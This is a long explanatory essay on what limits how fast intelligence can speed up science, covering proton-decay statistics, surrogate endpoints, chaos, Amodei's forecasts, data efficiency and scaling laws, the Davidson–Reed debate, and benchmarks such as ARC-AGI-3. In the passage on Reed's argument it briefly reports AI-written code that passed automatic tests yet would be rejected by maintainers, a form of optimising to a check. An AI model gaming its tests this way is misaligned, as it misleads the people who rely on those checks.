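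Physicists searching for proton decay make up for limited time by observing many protons at once, on a far larger scale. Some theories predict that protons decay, but with a lifetime far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Super-Kamiokande, a detector in a Japanese mine, therefore monitors the protons in a huge tank of water for the flash of light that a decay would cause. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) puts the proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, with 90% confidence.

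The data behind this limit were collected from 1996 to 2018 and amount to 450 kiloton-years (kilotons of water multiplied by years of observation). A kiloton of water contains about 3.3 × 10³² protons, so the total is 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. The physicists saw no such decay. At 90% confidence the 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.3, which would give a limit of 6.5 × 10³⁴ years for a perfect detector. Super-Kamiokande would detect only about 40% of these decays, which lowers the limit to close to the published figure.

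The limit has grown almost in proportion to the amount of data. The first figure in the table comes from *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*, by Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, and the Super-Kamiokande team updated it in papers from 2009, 2016 and 2020.

| Year | Kiloton-years of data | Lifetime is at least (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.5 | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 2009 | 140.9 | 8.2 × 10³³ |
| 2016 | 306 | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |
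| 2020 | 450 | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

This works only while almost nothing else looks like a decay. Once look-alikes are common, the limit grows only with the square root of the amount of data. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate for each of two other kinds of decay, about as many as expected from atmospheric neutrinos.

### Slow processes and early signs

A treatment that slows ageing over thirty years takes thirty years to show its full effect, however many people take it. A large trial can show part of the effect sooner. Roughly 2% of people aged about 70 in rich countries die each year. If a drug halved that rate, a one-year trial with 2,300 people per group would probably detect the difference, but it would not show what the drug does after twenty years.

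Researchers often avoid the wait by measuring an early sign in place of the outcome they care about. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lower blood pressure does not make patients feel better, but earlier trials showed that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Researchers testing a new blood pressure drug therefore need to show only that it lowers blood pressure, which is why the drug trial in the earlier example could last twelve weeks.

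A drop in irregular heartbeats turned out to be a poor sign that a drug saves lives. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the beats to reduce deaths. As *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this expectation in 1987. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but in 1989 an interim analysis found that more patients were dying on two of them, encainide and flecainide, than on a placebo. By the final report, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

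Philosophers often use this case to argue that trials are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by Bennett Holman, who thinks that drug companies' influence on the research makes the case a poor basis for that conclusion. Holman may be right about the general argument, but the case still shows that a sign can predict death and improve with treatment while the treatment kills people. Anyone proposing a quick measure of ageing has to rule this out, which takes a long trial unless suitable old records exist.

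### Small populations and one-off histories

Doing more work in parallel does not increase the number of countries available to study. Suppose all of the roughly 195 countries joined an experiment that randomly assigned half of them a new policy, and that 50% of countries would succeed without it. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the policy's effect only if the policy raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points. Countries also trade with and copy one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

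Some questions concern a single event. Nobody can rerun 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo to see whether the First World War still breaks out. A learner can study similar crises, or compare regions within a country, but it then has to assume that what it learns applies to the original event.

### Chaotic systems

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that nobody can forecast the weather on particular days more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that modern models extend this limit only modestly.

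Better instruments gain little because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately extends the forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by only 20. Lorenz's limit is stricter still, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose that the first improvement in the instruments adds five days to the forecast and that each later improvement adds 60% as much as the one before. The total gain is then

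5 + 3 + 1.8 + … = 12.5 days,

even after infinitely many improvements.

The 2025 paper challenges the two-week limit. It adjusted the starting conditions of a machine-learning weather model until the model reproduced past weather, and the model's forecasts then stayed accurate for at least 33 days. Forecasters can't make this adjustment in advance, because it uses the weather that followed. The same starting conditions helped a second model much less, so some of the adjustment probably made up for faults in the first model. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that the second model does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. The real limit may be longer than two weeks, but this result is weak evidence for that.

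Chaos limits forecasts of the weather on a particular day much more than it limits knowledge of averages. A learner can find out how much rain usually falls in April without being able to predict whether it will rain on 20 April next year.

### Amodei's estimate

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
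- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already can.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the speed of travel.

He expects intelligence to get around most of these over time, though not around physical laws. He guesses that "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

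Amodei bases this guess on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many more highly talented researchers could make ten times as many. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat some of them in sequence.

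Some experiments can be run at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example had to run each current through a fuse for twelve weeks. Finding the threshold by halving would take ten rounds, or 120 weeks. Testing 1,023 evenly spaced currents at once would give the same accuracy in twelve weeks, and two rounds of 31 fuses would give the same accuracy in 24 weeks. This works only because the engineer knows the possible next tests in advance. If the second experiment needs a microscope that the engineer can design only after seeing the first result, extra laboratories do not help.

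A long stage that nobody can shorten also limits how much a single project can speed up. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven and a half to test and approve. Instant discovery would cut the total from 12.5 years to 7.5, making the project only 1.7 times as fast. Ten times as many drugs could be in testing at once, but each would still take as long. Amodei's estimate therefore requires much faster trials wherever one advance depends on the results of another.

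Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. More effective drugs do need fewer trial patients, and one that halves deaths needs about a thirtieth as many as one that cuts them by a tenth. He also points out that COVID-19 vaccines won approval in nine months. But a large effect doesn't always show up early, and he accepts that researchers might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he predicts and not yet be able to tell.

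Amodei has since kept the long-term claim but described progress to date more cautiously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further, and that the response time of the physical world might still limit it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that clinical trials might eventually take one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replied that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier.

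Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) put the usual time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years and called on regulators to prepare standards for accepting simulations and new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases. This would remove some of the longest waits, but the heartbeat trials show why regulators should demand strong evidence that a surrogate endpoint is reliable.

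At an event later that month, he said his compressed century might come in a decade, but he did not expect it within two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Claude for Scientific Research* (2026, in Arabic). IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year.

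### Ways around the wait

Some commenters in a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay think he is too pessimistic. One doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way around his bottlenecks, since AI could put far more thought into them than humanity has put into any subject. Another expects human-like robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold, and very small machines to speed them up further. A third objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people. Amodei does expect AI to improve itself, but thinks other factors will limit the benefit.

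The first commenter is right that nobody has proved most of these waits are necessary. A list of known obstacles cannot rule out an experiment nobody has thought of. This makes the speed of progress uncertain, but it is not evidence that a shortcut exists for any particular question.

New instruments have already cut the time many measurements take. An international project took 13 years to sequence the first human genome, and laboratories can now sequence one in about a day. A learner that invents such instruments gains more than one that only runs old experiments faster, but it still has to build each instrument and check it against something already understood.

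People also leave existing data unused. Amodei's example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In the 2020 proton paper, physicists included water near the tank's walls that earlier analyses had left out. They gained about 64 kiloton-years from recordings they already had, equivalent to nearly three years of watching the original volume.

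Better use of old data might have saved lives in the heartbeat case as well. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the survivors with heart recordings at week six, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993. Early safety data had also linked flecainide to new rhythm problems. A learner that had read everything, including unpublished results, might well have suspected the harm before 1987, though ten deaths would have been too few to confirm it.

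Simulation can replace experiments when researchers know the relevant laws and can compute their consequences. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its engineers use simulations instead, which they check against records of more than a thousand earlier tests. Aircraft engineers also try out most designs on computers before building any.

### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold is the best-known success for the view that existing data can replace new experiments. It learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. It also used many protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. These sequences contain indirect evidence about shape, because two amino acids that tend to change together across related species probably touch in the folded protein.

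In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them, and by 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions. Laboratories were then adding roughly 14,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank. At that rate, measuring 200 million would have taken about 14,000 years. Some predictions are much less certain than others, but together they still save an enormous amount of laboratory time.

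AlphaFold is weaker support for simulation from known laws. Physicists already knew the laws that govern the atoms in a protein, yet, as Amodei notes, AlphaFold did much better than decades of physics modelling. It depended on half a century of laboratory work, and few other fields have such a large and orderly archive of data. Even the 2020 test required new experiments, because the judges compared the predictions with newly measured, unpublished structures.

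Knowing a protein's shape also does not answer most questions about medicine. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that computation alone cannot create a "virtual cell", a simulation of a whole living cell, because biologists do not yet know enough about how cells work. They often cannot even predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium.

A simulation can reveal consequences of its assumptions that nobody had worked out, but it cannot supply facts missing from both the assumptions and the data. If someone in 1987 had simulated a million heart patients with a model in which extra beats cause deaths and the drugs only suppress those beats, the drugs would have appeared to save lives, with a tiny margin of error. The real trial took about two years and 1,500 patients to show that the drugs increased deaths.

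## What AI systems show about data needs and experimental skill

AI systems trained from scratch learn from far more data than people do, but the newest ones are now good at exploring unfamiliar problems in few steps. The case for fast learning has two parts, choosing experiments well and learning from little data, and the record of AI systems supports the first much better than the second.

### How much people and models read

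The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares people with language models in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. The most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, though it is 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that self-driving cars need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 earlier years of the teenager's life count as preparation.

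A common objection is that evolution trained people for billions of years before they were born. Patel answers that the human genome is only 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for a trained brain. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters of two bits each. But a short program can specify a very good way of learning, so a small genome could still explain a large advantage. Patel thinks something like this happened, with evolution finding the right settings and goals and each brain learning the rest in its lifetime.

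People also bring a lot of earlier learning to any new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. Players needed less than two minutes to finish the original but more than 20 when the main visual clues were gone. Comparing an adult with a program that starts without this earlier learning therefore exaggerates how much better the adult's way of learning is.

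The comparison of words also leaves out the senses. Patel accepts that sights and sounds might be worth tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting bits gives a larger figure. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, which comes to some 2 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits for a collection of 40 trillion tokens. But successive views of the same room mostly repeat one another, and Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. Sensory data probably help children learn what words mean, but the number of bits is a poor measure of how much they help.

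Trained models can also learn from a prompt, the text a user gives them. A model that reads the instructions for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool straight away, much as an experienced programmer can. Forethought considers this kind of learning much more data-efficient than training from scratch, though it still has large weaknesses. One is that the model itself does not change, so it retains what it learned only while the text is available. Storing new knowledge permanently is harder. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), describes trained models as still "highly data-inefficient" at acquiring knowledge from small, specialised collections of text.

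This is also Patel's best reply to the objection about evolution. Even if the first trillions of tokens only make up for the model's lack of an evolutionary past, a trained model should then learn further skills with as little practice as an educated person needs. Instead, he says, AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, and the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

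### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models need less data to reach the same level, and the human brain has some 100 trillion connections, perhaps 20 times as many as a leading model has parameters (adjustable weights). Patel argues that this difference in size alone can't explain why people need less data than models. He bases his argument on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its training data.

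DeepMind researchers published the best-known scaling law in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average log loss when predicting the next token, using natural logarithms. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

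The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed amount of computing, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less data. The larger model lowers A/N^α by about α percent, and the smaller dataset raises B/D^β by about β percent. At the best split these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The penalty for finite size is then β/α times the penalty for finite data. With unlimited parameters the first penalty disappears, so the second can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old value. Since the second penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

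(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

A, B and E have dropped out, so the factor depends only on the exponents. The 2022 values, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a factor of 8.5.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found errors in the 2022 fit. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published graph and showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The fit's margins of error were so narrow that, by the square-root law, they would have required about 600,000 training runs, while the DeepMind researchers probably had 400 to 500. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, lower the factor from 8.5 to 7.1. Most of this saving comes from the first increases in model size. Ten times as many parameters cut the data needed by a factor of 3.5, and a hundred times as many cut it by a factor of 5.3.

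Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the best way to divide its training compute between model size and data. Under the corrected scaling law, a model of unlimited size would reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is still nearly a thousand times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood.

The limit of 7 or 8 applies only to models that start from the best split between parameters and training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 20. But companies often train smaller models on much more data because they are cheaper to run. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's site,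 leading models may use up to 100 times the best ratio. For a model at 100 times the best ratio, the corrected law implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 160. Patel's estimate of roughly ten is therefore too low for many real models, though 160 is still far short of 50,000.

The formula deserves little trust at this extreme. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fits badly only for models with very little data for their size, which is the case the argument depends on. Other formulas are possible too. On one set of training runs, the rival law in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the additive law's error when extrapolating in model size, but it was hardly better on the test furthest from the fitted data.

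A scaling law also describes only one way of training and doesn't limit what other ways can achieve. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, the same number as in Patel's estimate for a person. With the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it fitted accidental details of its training text. When they made the standard penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger, performance kept improving with model size. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved it further.

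Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of techniques, even with unlimited computing. In another test, their method learned more from 4 billion tokens of mathematical text than the standard one did from 73 billion. The first figure is an extrapolation from small models, but both results suggest that there were easy ways to reduce the data needed, which developers had little reason to look for while text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used for training grows fourfold a year while the amount of web text grows by 3%.

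Larger savings are possible when a program can practise in its own model of the task. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict how a video game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly on several games that require long exploration before any reward. The program used computing in place of data, as the case for fast learning requires, but it did so in small worlds with fixed rules and immediate results.

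None of these results includes a human score on the same scale. The scaling law compares models at equal loss, and people are worse than language models at guessing the next token, even though they learn many skills from less text. The evidence establishes that adding parameters to models trained in the usual way would not close the gap. Patel's broader conclusion that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether" is plausible but not established.

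### Better data or better methods?

If researchers had been steadily improving how efficiently models learn, the gap might close by itself. *pretraining progress is mostly data* tests how much recent progress came from better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and texts, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

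By 2025, better training text had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better training recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since adding together one effect for text and one for recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

These factors measure computing, not data. If model size and data shrink by the same factor, as they do when computing is split optimally between them, 3.7 times less computing corresponds to only about 1.9 times less data. So six years of published recipes roughly halved the amount of data needed, at least for small models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It estimates that one broad category of improvements, excluding the transformer itself, has probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

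The experiment has serious limits, most of them acknowledged in its write-up. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what companies use. Many innovations in model design help only at larger scales, where they keep training from breaking down. Careful selection of text may also matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from poor text too. The experiment tested only published methods, so it could not detect the effects of any that companies keep secret.

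The gain from better text is also limited, because most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages. Selection can raise the average quality only so far, and it cannot add facts that nobody wrote down.

### Would a shortage of data slow self-improving AI?

In 2026 several writers debated whether data would hold back AI systems that do AI research. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson expects AI to get around a shortage by inventing a learning method that needs as little data as human learning does. He thinks AI could then learn most jobs from a modest number of recordings. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job.

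Tom Reed disagrees. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that practice requires the real world. The internet is full of descriptions of tasks but has few records of people carrying them out. He compares learning to run a company from such text to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Programming is an exception because the code is both the product and the record of the work.

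Davidson's strongest evidence is that people exist, which proves that some physical system can learn from a human amount of data. But this doesn't show how long it would take to find another method. He concedes that it is unclear how much training efficiency has improved so far. The slow progress of published recipes is evidence against him, but the savings that Kim and colleagues found suggest that past progress is a poor guide to future progress, since few people were trying.

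Davidson's argument also requires that a learning method developed in a data centre work outside it. He argues that learning methods transfer between subjects much better than trained models do. AlphaZero could learn both chess and Go by the same method, although a network trained on one game cannot play the other. His other example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting but can do string theory. These examples give his argument limited support. Chess and Go both have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, and the brain evolved in the physical world before it handled abstract problems, whereas Davidson needs transfer in the opposite direction. His proposal to keep testing the method on a few real tasks is sensible because it would reveal a failure, but each test would take as long as the task itself.

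Davidson expects some delays even before AI leaves the data centre. Current models understand today's methods because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, no such pages will exist, so the next model will understand it less well. Once AI is better than human experts, it can no longer improve by imitating them. He argues that such handicaps slow every step of progress by about the same proportion, so each step can still be faster than the one before.

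Suppose successive steps would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5⅓ months, each two-thirds as long as the last. If every step takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the multiplier grows by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.375, all three take 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant multiplier, but nobody has measured it.

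Reed's argument has a similar gap. He is right that an algorithm cannot extract information from data that do not exist, but Davidson proposes to create the data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that even if every employee at a chip factory wore a camera, collecting the recordings would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add years. That estimate depends on how many recordings the future method needs, which is what he and Davidson dispute.

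Reed is more convincing about simulation. An AI that practises in its own simulation improves at whatever the simulation rewards. He cites a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that had passed an automatic test. More practice against the same test does not remove that error, just as more responses do not correct a biased survey. He adds that some data, such as whether customers will want a new product, do not exist until someone offers them the product. That seems right, although a guess based on past sales may be good enough to act on.

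Sceptics usually cite the self-driving car. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but driving has taken decades because a car cannot crash millions of times to learn. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI companies, also told Transformer that the number of suitable experts limits how fast anyone can build these environments.

Davidson's 300 years of experience also differ from 300 years of one career, because four months of recordings from 1,000 managers can't show both a decision and its results five years later. For jobs with quick feedback, such as bookkeeping, his plan could work within months if the data-efficient method exists. For jobs with slow feedback, the AI would need old records or have to wait for results. Transformer reports that both sides expect some delay of this kind.

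### Finding laws from measurements

Programs that search for physical laws are a more direct test of the claim about the falling apple. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that found equations for moving objects, such as masses on springs and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). It began with random formulas, kept and recombined those that best fitted the measurements, and favoured short ones. Without any knowledge of physics, it found formulas for quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as energy. It needed 30 to 40 hours for the double pendulum, but seven or eight when it started from terms it had found for simpler systems.

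Someone soon offered this as evidence for *That Alien Message*. A critic replied that people had already done most of the work. They gave the program positions and velocities instead of video, picked heavy objects that air hardly slows, and told it to look for quantities that do not change. The critic said that people who stage such demonstrations give a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then admire it for finding the last. Yudkowsky agreed that the program did not support what he had claimed for a superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The program still did its narrow task far faster than a person could have. Its faster solution of the double pendulum also illustrates how much a learner gains from knowing about related problems.

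A newer experiment shows that a model can predict motion well without having found the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' later positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which would have been easy if it had been using Newton's law. It did poorly, and the formulas that best fit its predictions were wrong and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

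If a planet moves steadily around a circle, someone who has seen two successive positions can find the third by turning through the same angle again, without any idea of force. Training that rewards only predicting the next position does not favor Newton's law over this shortcut, but the shortcut fails when the task changes. The result from Vafa and colleagues therefore shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a learner has found the right theory. They tested a small model trained only on orbits, so their result does not show that large models trained on physics textbooks lack Newton's law.

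In both experiments, people chose the data. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, lets a language model choose its own measurements. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, with the familiar laws altered so that the model cannot rely on memory. For example, in a simulated world where gravity falls off with a different power of distance, the model sets the masses and distances and reads off the force. If doubling the distance reduces the force to 35%, the power is 1.5, so two exact measurements can be enough to find it.

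The strongest models of 2025 solved many of the simpler tasks. They succeeded much less often when the law was part of a more complicated system, and even slight measurement noise made them do worse. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes lowered their performance, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted and stopped exploring. Models have improved in the year since these results, but people make the same mistake, as the researchers did when they tested only the lowest and highest doses of a drug.

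### Exploring unfamiliar games

The fastest recent progress is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and must discover what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline. At the test's release, the score for each completed level was

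(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves does not count against it. The test thus comes close to measuring how many experiments a learner needs in a new situation, apart from whatever it learned beforehand.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If GPT-6 Astra had completed every level with the same efficiency, that score would mean it took about 1.26 times as many actions as the human baseline. It probably solved some levels efficiently and failed others.

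These scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models, but the difference suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already seen rather than in working out the rules.

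Sceptics can no longer cite this test as evidence that AI systems cannot learn by exploring, as they could six months earlier. The result also counts somewhat against Reed's view that models become good only at what they have practised, because the official games were new to them. However, developers may have trained their models on many similar games, and the score does not account for that practice.

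ARC-AGI-3 is also a very easy environment to experiment in. Every action has an immediate, exact result, and the designers made sure that a person could work out the rules in a short session. A drug trial has none of these advantages. The scores are good evidence that AI can choose informative actions when feedback is quick, but they don't show how it would cope with noisy results or a twelve-week wait for them.

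### Discoveries in the laboratory

With real discoveries, it is harder to tell what the AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group's account is right, those four years of work should be counted as part of what the discovery required, just as the choice of measurements should be for Schmidt and Lipson's program. Claude may still have noticed something that people had missed.

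Automated laboratories give a clearer count of experiments. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that searched for better mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot could vary ten ingredients and used the results so far to choose each batch of experiments. In eight days it carried out 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with. Testing every combination of just three amounts of each ingredient would have taken 59,049 experiments, or almost two years at the same pace.

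The robot saved so many experiments because good mixtures resemble one another, which made each result informative about many untested combinations. However, its designers had already chosen the ten ingredients, and it could not have discovered an eleventh however many experiments it ran. It also didn't have to explain why the best mixtures worked. The chemists wanted a more active mixture, and each measurement showed within hours how much progress the robot had made.
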